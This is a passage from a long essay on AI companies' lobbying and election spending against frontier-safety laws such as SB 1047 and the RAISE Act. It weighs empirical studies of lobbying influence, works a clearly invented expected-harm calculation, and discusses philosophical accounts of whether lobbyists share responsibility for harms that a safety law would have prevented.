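The industry also tried to change who sits in Congress. In August 2025, two political consultants, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, launched the super PAC Leading the Future to support candidates who favour light regulation and a national framework. According to NOTUS, its main donors that year included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investors Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway, and the AI company Perplexity. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found in official filings that Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in 2025. Citation Needed's tracker lists another $12.5 million from each of them in February 2026.

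The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) put the network's size at $140 million in August 2026. The network includes several super PACs and a non-profit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors and presents its campaigns against stricter rules as a grassroots movement.

The network's first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had written the RAISE Act, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a softened version in December 2025, soon after Trump's executive order. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and he lost the June 2026 primary to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher.

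The industry's spending against Bores was certainly an attempt to punish a legislator for writing a safety law, but spending on the other side makes it hard to conclude that it worked. Fortune (2026) reports that pro-safety super PACs spent $19 million supporting Bores, more than twice as much as his opponents. Anthropic backs one of them, Public First Action, and announced a $20 million donation to it in February 2026. Because several groups contributed to the $19 million, it's unclear how much of Anthropic's money went into this race. Lasher, whom no AI company had spent heavily to elect, told supporters that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Bores thought the spending had at least drawn attention to AI.

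Other legislators may still have learned that writing a safety bill can attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising, though they could also have learned that it attracts even more in support.

The network's record in other races depends on which races are counted. Fox News reported in April that it had won a string of early primaries and was moving into several more. These were in safe Republican seats, and President Trump had already endorsed two of the three candidates the network promised to support. Winning such a race shows little about how much influence the network's money has.

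The network became more cautious in the general election. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on it and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

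Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November, including the South Carolina candidate who was their largest general-election bet. The rival Public First network called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though it had an obvious interest in saying so.

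White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the next morning. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. These totals combine the two industries, so they are a poor measure of Leading the Future by itself. The super PACs deny that they lost, and White (2026) concedes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that they were undefeated in safe seats.

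### OpenAI's turn to the states

In 2025 Lehane asked California to accept federal agreements or the European code in place of its own rules. By September 2026 he was praising state laws under the name "reverse federalism". Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reports that OpenAI had asked California to toughen a state law it once fought and had also requested mandatory federal rules. Meanwhile, Brockman was helping to fund a super PAC that wants to override state laws.

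One explanation is that OpenAI adapted to events. Congress had rejected the moratorium, several large states were legislating anyway, and similar laws in those states would give the company fairly consistent rules. On this reading, the public also benefits from having some protection while Congress debates.

Stan offers a more suspicious explanation, that OpenAI's positions are consistent only on "who holds the pen", meaning who writes the law. A company that helps write the laws in California and New York can later ask Congress to adopt the same text as a national ceiling. On this view, OpenAI's support for state laws is a step towards preemption.

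Both explanations fit what OpenAI has done so far. Brockman made his donations personally, and OpenAI may disagree with him. But a state senator who hears OpenAI's lobbyist praise state legislation might reasonably ask why the company's president is paying to defeat people who write it.

Companies' responses to Trahan's new bill can help distinguish between the explanations. A company that wants strong rules, and turned to the states because Congress is slow, has little reason to oppose a federal floor, but one that wants state laws mainly as a model for a federal ceiling has good reason to resist it.

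### Is one national rule better?

Supporters of preemption argue that developers can't sensibly follow 50 different sets of rules. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act make this argument in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. If two states define a safety incident even slightly differently, a company has to pay lawyers to decide what to report to each, which doesn't make anyone safer.

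Another argument for overriding state laws is democratic. When a developer changes a model to satisfy California, the change also affects people in Ohio, who can't vote in California. OpenAI's argument against SB 1047, that weapons risks need federal expertise, applies here too.

The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier safety than the number of state AI laws suggests. Most of those enacted in 2025 were about other subjects, such as deepfakes, privacy and automated hiring. Trahan's office named only three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois, as closely related to the FRONTIER Act's safety rules, and a large developer can afford to comply with three similar laws.

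Opponents of preemption also point to Congress's record. Carson argues that for two decades the states have been a "backstop" when Congress failed to hold technology companies to account. The history of these proposals supports him. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate rejected the moratorium, and the RAISE Act and the Illinois law followed. If the moratorium had passed, the states probably could not have enforced any of these laws, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have had less to build on.

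Federal legislators could reduce much of the duplication under a floor by letting one audit or incident report count in every state. Companies would still have to watch for stricter state laws, so a floor can't give them full uniformity. A company can therefore reasonably ask for a strong ceiling on a few subjects, like the one in the July bill. The ten-year moratorium is much harder to defend as a way to get one national rule, because it would have removed the states' rules without creating a national one.

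## How much difference does lobbying make to laws and to harm?

AI companies opposed SB 1047 and Governor Newsom vetoed it, but he might have done so anyway. On Gardner's account of complicity, policy staff share blame for the result only if their work contributed to it. Political scientists and economists have tried for decades to measure how much lobbying changes laws. Two of the most careful estimates, neither of them about AI, differ by a factor of more than 200.

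### Why influence is hard to measure

Counting how often lobbyists get what they want can be a misleading measure of their influence, because they choose which bills to lobby on. A trade association that opposes only bills that would have failed anyway will have an excellent record and no influence. A company that spends most on the bills it fears most may lose often, and its money will look wasted even if it nearly changed the result.

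Both sides also lobby. Suppose a company talks two senators out of supporting a bill and a campaign group talks two others into it. The vote total is the same as if nobody had lobbied, so a researcher who sees only the final vote may conclude that lobbying did nothing. But if the company had not lobbied, the bill would have had two more votes.

Lobbyists can also succeed by keeping a bill from passing. But most bills die in committee without a vote, so Ruth's letter may have killed her bill, or the bill may have been about to die anyway. Provisions can also survive a bill's failure, because legislators move them from one bill to another. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, gives the example of an energy bill that failed in Congress in 2008. Legislators put its solar tax credit into the bank bailout, which passed. Anyone who looked only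 at the energy bill would have recorded a loss for solar lobbyists, even though they got the tax credit. California legislators similarly carried the requirement for a published safety plan over from SB 1047 to SB 53.

### What studies of Congress found

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues asked Washington lobbyists to name the last federal issue they had worked on, so that the sample would not include only famous fights. This produced a list of 98 issues, many of them obscure. The researchers then identified everyone active on each side, added up each side's resources, and followed the issues for about four years. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. The richer side won about half the time (45% to 56%, depending on the measure of wealth).

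One reason was that rich and poor groups often worked together. Telephone companies, for instance, recruited consumer groups to help fight a tax on phone bills. Another was that heavy lobbying by one side usually provoked the other to respond in kind. Defending existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. Having allies in the middle ranks of government, such as committee chairs, also helped.

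That result shows that a side's money does not predict whether it wins, but a side might still lose if it stopped lobbying altogether. Existing policy also reflects earlier lobbying, so a study of attempts to change it will miss some of the power that rich groups have.

The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts Baumgartner and colleagues' book with a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared the positions of about 40 leading interest groups and industries with the outcomes of about 2,000 policy questions. They found that these groups' positions did help predict what the government did. The findings differ partly because Gilens and Page looked only at the most powerful lobbies, while Baumgartner and colleagues included everyone who took part. Google and Meta more closely resemble the lobbies that Gilens and Page studied.

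Kang estimated the effect of lobbying spending on all 538 energy policies that Congress considered in 2007 and 2008. She tracked each policy from bill to bill, and 45 became law. She then built a model in which coalitions of energy companies decide how much to spend for or against each policy. On average, their lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by only 0.054 percentage points. When both sides lobbied, about 20% of their effects cancelled out.

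Yet the companies earned a return of 137% to 152% on their lobbying, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition. If a policy is worth $500 million, raising its chance of winning by 0.1 percentage points is worth $500,000. Similarly, a lobbyist who barely changes a bill's chances can still add a serious risk if the bill would have prevented something terrible.

Kang's estimate depends on strong assumptions. Lobbying reports do not show how much a company spent on each policy, so she inferred it by assuming that companies spend until another dollar would bring only a dollar of expected benefit. Real companies may misjudge this or keep lobbyists on staff out of habit. She also counts the efforts of campaign groups and smaller companies as part of a policy's chance of passing before the major companies spend anything, so 0.054 points is the effect of only the major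 companies' lobbying spending.

The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode got a far larger figure from a single bill. The Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions, passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and died in the Senate the next year. They explain how they worked out which companies stood to gain or lose in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* (Gabbatiss, 2019). At the time, people could bet on whether the bill would pass. If a company's share price tended to fall when the odds of it passing rose, investors expected the bill to hurt the company. Meng and Rode compared these expected gains and losses with each company's lobbying spending, and used a model to estimate how the lobbying affected the bill.

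EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* calculated that lobbying lowered the Waxman–Markey climate bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Earlier research had put the worldwide climate damage from the bill's failure at $467 billion. Multiplying that by the 13-percentage-point drop gives about $60 billion as the expected social cost of the lobbying.

Meng acknowledges in Springer Nature Communities' *Learning from past climate policy failures* that people have given other reasons for the bill's failure: Senator Ted Kennedy died and a Republican won his seat, President Obama put health care first, and the Tea Party movement was growing. The economists' method does not fully rule these out. They also studied only publicly traded companies, so their figure leaves out lobbying by private firms and campaign groups.

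The estimates of 0.054 and 13 points conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. Kang averaged over hundreds of provisions, more than 70% of which never reached the floor of either chamber. The other study looked at Waxman-Markey, a single huge and closely contested bill. Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on it, more than the whole energy sector spent on federal lobbying in the two years Kang studied.

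In these studies, lobbying was better at blocking policies than at getting them passed. Companies that expected to lose from the Waxman-Markey climate bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, although the likely winners spent at least as much. When both sides lobbied on an energy policy, Kang estimated that opponents had about five times as much effect as supporters, though with a wide margin of error. Baumgartner and colleagues' finding about defenders of existing policy is consistent with this.

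### Does this apply to AI?

Two things should help AI companies do better than these averages. Frontier AI had almost no binding safety rules in 2024, so anybody who opposed a new law was defending the status quo. AI companies also faced less opposition from other businesses. General Electric stood to gain from Waxman-Markey and lobbied on it heavily, but few large companies would make money from compulsory safety tests. This opposition had grown somewhat by 2026, when Anthropic was helping to fund pro-safety election campaigns.

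The outcome of SB 1047 also depended on one man, Governor Newsom, whereas a lobbyist's influence in Congress is spread across 535 members and many points at which a bill can stall. A few good conversations might change a governor's mind, or he might have decided before the first letter arrived. No researcher has estimated how much the lobbying influenced Newsom. Waxman-Markey is the better comparison for a prominent bill with a close finish, so an effect of several percentage points is more plausible than Kang's average, but this is a judgement by analogy.

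Studies that measure only whether a bill passed also miss much of what AI policy staff do. Anthropic's letter probably helped to remove SB 1047's penalties for unsafe conduct that had not yet caused harm, but it did not determine whether the bill passed the legislature.

### Studies of AI lobbying

Most research on AI lobbying is about which tactics companies use. Some of it looks for regulatory capture, a state in which regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They asked which channels of influence mattered most:

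| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, including private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise influencing academics | 10 |
| Managing information, for example by withholding details of how a model works | 9 |
| Status, when officials defer to famous executives or technical experts | 7 |
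| Influencing the media | 7 |

The interviewees' answers help explain why lobbying totals are a poor measure of influence. A company that persuades Congress to think of AI as a race with China has influenced every later bill on AI, but no filing will link that to a particular vote. One interviewee, who had worked in Congress, said companies like to argue about technical details because they know more than anyone else in the room.

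The interviews are still weak evidence of how much lobbying changes policy. An expert who names a channel of influence believes that companies use it and that it matters, but may be wrong about how much. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, so nobody from the industry could dispute the answers. Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy. They worried more about rules that were too weak than about the older fear that big companies would use strict rules to keep out competitors.

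In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and political donations to "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common accompanying argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 of the articles.

These counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from a collection that their own experts had put together, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters stories from a systematic search. Two people coded each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100, though they later settled their differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show whether the mechanisms affected regulation. Investigators can use the list of mechanisms to decide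 what to look for, but a high count could come from an industry that tries many of them with little success.

Public comments are easier to study, because US agencies publish them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. This does not fit one theory of capture, in which companies overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies can interpret. Tran and colleagues concluded that companies probably do not capture AI policy through comments alone, but this conclusion does not cover private meetings.

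They also describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the places where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cite comments they reject, especially those from rich organisations, so that the rule will survive a lawsuit. A policy manager could therefore show her boss a regulation that cites the company ten times even though her work did not change it.

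Counting lobbyists has the same weakness. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that the watchdog group Public Citizen found that 3,570 people, 26% of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI in 2025. Yet that year the Senate dropped the moratorium the industry had wanted on state AI laws.

Following one request through to the decision gives better evidence that a tactic worked. The evidence is stronger if the request was specific, the text changed soon afterwards, few others were asking for the same thing, and somebody involved in the decision explains it. Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 were specific and the bill changed soon afterwards, but other companies wanted some of the same changes. Stanislas Polu's statement that the French government had adopted his position within a week is unusually direct evidence, but he is a lobbyist with a reason to think well of his own work. The case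 that lobbying caused Newsom's veto is weaker, because he rejected one of the companies' main arguments and gave some reasons of his own.

### Estimating the harm

Meng and Rode's method can be adapted to AI with a simple formula:

**Expected harm added = fall in the law's chance of passing × yearly risk the law would remove × size of the harm × years until a comparable law**

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that lobbying cut SB 1047's chance of becoming law by 10 percentage points, and that the most powerful models have a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that kills 10,000 people. If the law would have prevented a tenth of such catastrophes, it would have removed a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000. If a comparable law arrived a year later, the expected harm from the lobbying is 0.1 × 0.001 × 10,000 × 1, or one death.

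That figure is an average over many possible outcomes. In nearly all of them nobody dies, and in a very few, 10,000 people die. A year without a catastrophe doesn't reduce the figure to zero, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely still put people at risk. The figure also covers the whole campaign against the bill, so one employee's contribution would usually be much smaller.

The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time while the others stay the same. The range for the first input runs from roughly Kang's average to Meng and Rode's estimate. The other ranges are guesses.

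| Input | Starting value | Low and high values | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of passing | 10 points | 0.05 and 13 points | 0.005 and 1.3 |
| Yearly risk removed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 | 0.01 and 10 |
| Deaths in a catastrophe | 10,000 | 1,000 and 100,000 | 0.1 and 10 |
| Years until a comparable law | 1 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 |

With these ranges, the estimate depends most on how much risk the law would remove. This is also the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on both how dangerous the models are and how well the law would work. Large developers had already promised to run similar tests, so SB 1047 might have changed their behaviour only a little. It would have mattered more for a careless developer like the one in Ruth's story, provided that the tests revealed the danger and the developer acted on the results.

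Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone would enter 8 billion deaths. With the other inputs unchanged, the estimate is then 80 expected deaths, even if the law would remove a yearly risk of only 1 in 10 million. This is why people who take extinction seriously can regard a small change in a bill's chances as grave. But nobody can measure a risk that small, and the estimate is zero if the law would not have reduced the risk of extinction.

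The number of years depends on whether SB 53 counts as comparable to SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026, a year after most of SB 1047's duties would have begun. If the two laws were equally good, the veto added one year of extra risk. But SB 53 is weaker, so suppose it removes half as much risk as SB 1047 would have. The lobbying then adds one expected death for 2025 and half a death for each later year until a stronger law arrives. The total is 1.5 by the end of 2026 and 3 by the end of 2029, by which point more of the expected deaths come from the law's weaker content than from the delay.

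This calculation assumes that SB 1047 would have stayed in force. Companies might have challenged it in court, and the law might have led more members of Congress to vote for the moratorium. Either could shorten the period in which the veto made a difference.

### If the law would have done harm

The formula also covers laws that would have increased the risk of a catastrophe. The risk removed is then negative, and lobbying against the law made people safer. This could happen if the law held back careful developers while less careful ones abroad took the lead. If the law would have raised the yearly risk by 1 in 2,000 and the other starting values stay the same, the campaign against it saves half a life in expectation.

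Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies, from the printing press to ChatGPT, tend to provoke fear and then hasty legislation, which protects established companies, discourages experiments and is hard to update. He would rely mostly on general laws, such as those that let people sue someone whose carelessness hurts them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from AI companies and from professions that AI threatens, such as lawyers and doctors, who might use the regulator to protect their jobs.

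The warning about outdated rules partly applies to SB 1047, because its dollar thresholds could rise only with inflation. But its duty of reasonable care came from the general negligence law that Dickinson prefers. Lawsuits are also a poor remedy for the largest disasters, because a company that has caused 10,000 deaths may be unable to pay the damages, and the threat of damages it could never pay gives it little extra reason to be careful.

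The formula also leaves out the benefits of AI, and a law that reduces catastrophes can still cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays those benefits. Suppose SB 1047 had slowed medical research enough to cause 20 deaths in its first year. A campaign that cut its chance of passing by 10 percentage points would then prevent two expected deaths from the delay, against the one expected death it caused in the original example. Opponents who rely on this argument need some reason to think the delay would be that long. If the largest developers meant to keep their promise to run similar tests, the law would have removed less risk, but it would also have caused less delay.

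## Can lobbyists be responsible for harm when legislators cast the votes and others build the systems?

Even if lobbying against a safety bill makes a catastrophe more likely, other people make the choices that lead to it. In Ruth's case, four choices separate her draft letter from the deaths at the hospital:

1. A vice-president signs the letter and sends it.
2. Legislators reject the bill.
3. Another developer releases its model without running the tests.
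4. A criminal uses the model to attack the hospital network.

Ruth tried to influence only the legislators and never dealt with the developer or the criminal. She can say that the legislators made the decision, and that she only opposed a safeguard while other people did the harm.

A simpler case makes these defences easier to examine. Owen works for the hotel owners of a riverside town, who don't want a flood barrier to spoil the view. The barrier would cost $20 million and cut the yearly chance of a serious flood from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500. Owen persuades the town council not to build it. Three years later the river floods and drowns eleven people whom the barrier would have saved.

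### The council made the decision

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that people usually stop tracing a harm backwards when they reach somebody's voluntary act. On their view, a second person's "free deliberate and informed act" breaks the connection between the first person and the result if the second meant to exploit the situation. Summers (2018) argues in *Commonsense Causation in the Law* that psychological experiments support their account of how ordinary people think about causes.

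Britain's highest court relied on this idea in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (WLR Daily, 2007). It ruled that a person who supplies an illegal drug is never guilty of manslaughter if a fully informed, responsible adult freely takes the drug and dies. Owen might claim to be in the same position, since he supplied arguments and the councillors chose what to do with them.

But the supplier only gave the user an opportunity, whereas Owen worked to get a particular decision. Hart and Honoré made an exception for people who give somebody else a reason to act. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law* lists bribing, advising and persuading as examples. In these cases we say that one person "induced" another to act, and the first can remain responsible even though the second acted voluntarily. Lobbying is an attempt to induce a decision, so the principle excuses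 Owen much less than it seems to. How far he is responsible depends on how he persuaded the council.

Suppose Owen was honest. He gave the councillors the engineers' figures, told them who was paying him, and argued that $20 million would save more lives if they spent it on ambulances. A councillor's job is to hear from interested people and judge what they say. If the decision was reasonable given what everyone knew, the deaths are a terrible result of a fair process, and Owen may have no wrong to share in. If it was foolish, most of the blame belongs to the councillors, who had the facts and the authority. Owen shares the blame if he could see the decision was foolish and pressed for it anyway.

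Now suppose Owen told the councillors that the yearly chance of a serious flood was 1 in 1,000, though he knew the true figure. They still chose freely, but their choice was not informed, so it does not break the causal connection between his lie and the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives a similar example, in which officials deceive young offenders into thinking that they are supposed to vandalise some yachts. A criminal court would treat the offenders as "innocent agents" and hold the officials directly responsible. The councillors are not as innocent, because they knew Owen was working for the hotels and they could have telephoned the engineers. But their carelessness doesn't reduce his responsibility. In the common law, everyone who contributes substantially to a harm is normally fully responsible for it, however many others contributed.

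False promises can mislead as much as false figures. An English appeal court considered a weak swimmer who goes out to sea because a friend has falsely promised to rescue them if needed. The promise makes the swim seem safer than it is. Owen would mislead the council in the same way if he promised that the hotels would install pumps, knowing that they would not. A company would also do this if it told legislators that its voluntary tests made a law unnecessary but did not intend to run them.

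A hidden motive is different. In the case of Field, who had plied a man with whisky in the hope of killing him, the court held that the man's decision to drink was not informed because he did not know of the plan. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on causation in criminal law, objects that the man knew he was drinking whisky. By the same reasoning, councillors with accurate figures are informed about the barrier even if they don't know why the hotels oppose it, though they might have checked Owen's claims more carefully if they had known.

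In a third version, Owen tells the councillors that the hotel owners will spend $500,000 to unseat anyone who votes for the barrier, and he says nothing about floods. The threat of losing an election doesn't make a councillor's choice involuntary, so a councillor who gives in is to blame. Owen is to blame too, because a threat, like a bribe, gives somebody a reason to act. That reason also has nothing to do with whether the town needs a barrier, which is what the councillors are supposed to be deciding.

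The philosopher Joel Feinberg criticised Hart and Honoré for treating this as a yes-or-no question. He compared influencing somebody to pulling a trigger. If a person acts only under very strong pressure, the act belongs partly to whoever applied it, but if the slightest push is enough, the act is mostly the person's own. On this view, Owen is more responsible for the vote of a councillor who had campaigned for the barrier than for the vote of one who was looking for an excuse to oppose it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* adds that people who knowingly exploit a weakness cannot excuse themselves by pointing out how little pressure they needed.

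### The developer and the criminal

Ruth's case also involves a developer who skips the tests and a criminal who attacks a hospital. She did not persuade either of them, so the exception for giving reasons does not apply. Hart and Honoré made another exception for people who provide an opportunity that others are known to exploit. Someone who leaves a borrowed car unlocked in an area with many thefts can be responsible when a thief takes it. Feinberg similarly thought that the more predictable a person's behaviour is, the less it breaks the causal connection between an earlier act and the harm.

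Ruth could hardly call the criminal's behaviour unexpected, because the bill was meant to deal with people who misuse AI models. She could hardly call the developer's carelessness unexpected either, because there would be little need for a law if every developer could be relied on to test its models.

This reasoning covers only the kinds of harm the safeguard was meant to prevent. In a British case, an unlicensed driver was driving carefully when a man high on heroin swerved into his path and died. The Supreme Court held that the unlicensed driver had not caused the death, even though the crash would not have happened if he had stayed at home. *Novus Actus and Beyond* concludes from this that people are responsible only for the kinds of risk that make their conduct wrong. If a fraudster later used the untested model to write convincing emails, Ruth would not be responsible for the fraud just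 because the bill would have delayed the model's release.

### The river did the killing

Owen's other defence is that he did not drown anybody. He prevented the council from building something that would have prevented the deaths. Philosophers call this double prevention, and they disagree about whether it counts as causing harm.

In *Two Concepts of Causation*, the philosopher Ned Hall imagines a wartime mission in which Suzy flies a bomber towards a target and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot down Suzy, and she bombs the target. Without Billy, the bombing would not have happened. But the fight took place hundreds of miles from Suzy, who never knew about it, and it had no effect on her plane or her bombs.

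Hall concludes that "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. Event B depends on event A if B would not have happened without A. A produces B if A helps bring B about through a connected series of steps. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but Suzy produces the bombing.

Hall argues that a single relation could not fill both roles. We normally think that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Suppose the enemy pilot got up in time to fly only because his alarm clock rang. Without the alarm, Billy would have had nobody to shoot, and without Billy's shot, there would have been no bombing. If causation were only dependence, the alarm would therefore be a cause of the bombing. That is absurd, because the alarm only enabled a pilot to threaten the mission.

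Whether a harm depends on someone's actions can also change because of events elsewhere. If the enemy pilot's commanders had been about to call him home, the bombing would not have depended on Billy, even if he and Suzy had done the same things. If the town had been about to run out of money for the barrier, the deaths would not have depended on Owen, however hard he lobbied.

In the original flood case, the deaths depend on Owen's lobbying, but the river produces them. This does not show that he is innocent. Hall argues that dependence is what matters when we decide what to do. A bad player who cares only about the team winning should stay on the bench, even though playing would give them a chance to help produce the win. When Owen decides whether to lobby, he should likewise ask what will happen to the town if he succeeds, and give little weight to the fact that the river, not he, would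 produce the deaths.

In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Bradford Skow (2023) points out that some double prevention is plainly causation. In many guns, a catch holds back the spring that fires the gun, and pulling the trigger moves the catch. The shooter prevents the catch from stopping the spring, but nobody thinks this makes the shooter less of a killer.

Skow explains this by pointing out that the catch was already holding the spring back. He calls removing a safeguard that is already holding something back "interrupting" double prevention, and he counts it as causation. He does not count "blocking", which is stopping a safeguard before it starts to hold anything back. Owen blocked the barrier, because the town never built it. On Skow's account, he would have caused the deaths if the town had built the barrier and he had opened its gates while the river was pressing against them.

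On Skow's test, even destroying a safeguard that already exists can count as blocking it rather than interrupting it. If Owen demolished a finished barrier during a dry summer, he would only be blocking it, because it would not yet be holding back any water. Yet he would have no better excuse than if he had opened the gates. Judge Tally also counts as a blocker, because the warning he stopped had not yet held back the killers. Blocking a safeguard can therefore be very wrong even if it is not a way of causing harm. Skow thinks blocking is generally less bad than interrupting, but says he does not place much weight on this moral argument.

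### Is enabling harm as bad as doing it?

Many philosophers accept the doctrine of doing and allowing, the view that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it (Woollard 2024, *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*). On this view, pushing someone into a river is worse, other things being equal, than failing to pull them out. Enabling harm, which means removing an obstacle that would have stopped it, is hard to classify as either doing or allowing, because the person who removes the obstacle acts but the danger comes from elsewhere.

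The philosopher Philippa Foot counted enabling harm as a kind of allowing harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, she based this on people having a strong right not to be interfered with and a weaker right to be helped. Samuel Rickless agrees with her, and applies this view to cases in which somebody removes a barrier to an existing danger. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* mentions a dispute about whether Foot meant to go that far.

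A case from Jeff McMahan makes this view hard to accept. A person jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter has put a net underneath, but an enemy of the person pulls it away. This looks like killing. Rickless replies that the enemy's malice distorts our judgement. If a passer-by moved the same net to catch five other people, we would be more willing to say that he had allowed one person to die.

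Rickless's reply helps Owen only a little. Owen bears the residents no malice, but he is not saving five other people either. Even merely allowing eleven people to drown for the sake of a hotel's view would be very hard to justify. The argument about ambulances would be a much better defence, if it was true and his real reason.

McMahan thinks that removing protection is sometimes doing harm and sometimes allowing it. Removing protection merely allows harm if you provided it yourself and it either needs your continued help or has not yet started to work. Someone who cancels their own donation to a poor village allows people to die, while the enemy who takes the firefighter's net kills. The council therefore merely allows the drownings when it drops its own plan. Owen was not going to provide the barrier, so he can't claim the same permission for himself. But he persuaded the council to change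 its mind rather than taking the barrier away from it, and it is unclear whether that counts as doing or allowing harm under McMahan's test. McMahan accepts that one person can act on another's behalf, which might cover the council's own adviser but is harder to apply to somebody who works for the hotels.

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland treat enabling harm as distinct from both doing and allowing it. They argue that people should give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. Suppose Owen will lose his job unless he helps the hotels. He should certainly lose it rather than open the gates of a working barrier during a flood. He might not have to give it up just to campaign for a barrier. On Barry and Øverland's view, he should be willing to sacrifice more to avoid helping to defeat a barrier than to campaign for one, but less than to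 avoid opening the gates.

This middle position fits lobbying best because it accounts for both what Owen did and what he did not do. It can look strange from the victims' side, since they drown either way. In a passage quoted in *doing and allowing*, McMahan himself doubted that the way somebody brings about a result could matter more than the result. But treating all enabling as doing harm would be too strict. The essay *Shouldn’t it matter to the victim?* mentions people who advise on grant applications. If removing a barrier to harm always counted as doing harm, a reviewer who honestly advised against funding a clinic would be doing harm to its patients.

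### Whose safeguard, and whose danger?

Matthew Hanser describes cases like Owen's as preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is normally no worse than allowing harm, but that it is worse if the person kept the victims from getting something that wasn't his. If the residents' taxes would have paid for the barrier, Owen kept them from using their own money to protect themselves. If the council would have made the hotels pay the whole $20 million, he was defending his employers' money, which is closer to cancelling a donation.

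AI companies can use this argument, because SB 1047 would have made developers pay for their own tests. But AI developers create the dangers that the tests are meant to find, whereas the hotels did not create the danger from the river. A closer comparison is a town where the hotels had drained a marsh that used to soak up floodwater. The owners would be opposing protection against a danger they had made worse.

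In his work on people who fail to undo their own harm, Jason Hanna describes a woman who puts poison in a teapot in the morning and can still warn the man who will drink from it that afternoon. Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could instead save five strangers from drowning, which would normally take priority. But she may not run over an unconscious person to deliver the warning in time. Failing to stop a danger you created is therefore worse than allowing other harm, but not as bad as doing new harm.

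A company that releases a dangerous model and lobbies against rules that would make it safer is in a similar position, and goes further by discouraging others from stepping in. This makes its lobbying worse than the same lobbying by an outsider. This reasoning does not apply to the attack in Ruth's story, because a different company made the model. Ruth's company is more like a hotel that left the marsh alone but opposed the barrier.

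### Blocking a bill and weakening a law

Suppose the barrier already exists and Owen persuades the council to tear it down. This seems worse than persuading the council not to build one. Families may have bought houses near the river because of the barrier, and the town may have a record of floods it has stopped. Before the barrier was built, Owen could at least argue that it might not work.

But the residents may have had a right to the barrier from the start. Skow discusses a principle that explains why doctors may sometimes turn off life support. Under this principle, removing protection is like allowing harm if the removal only returns people to the position they would have been in without it, and if leaving them there in the first place would have been acceptable. If a town owes its residents protection from a 1 in 50 chance of a serious flood, the second condition fails, and both refusing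 to build the barrier and tearing it down would be wrong.

The table applies these views to policy staff whose work contributes to harm that a law would have prevented.

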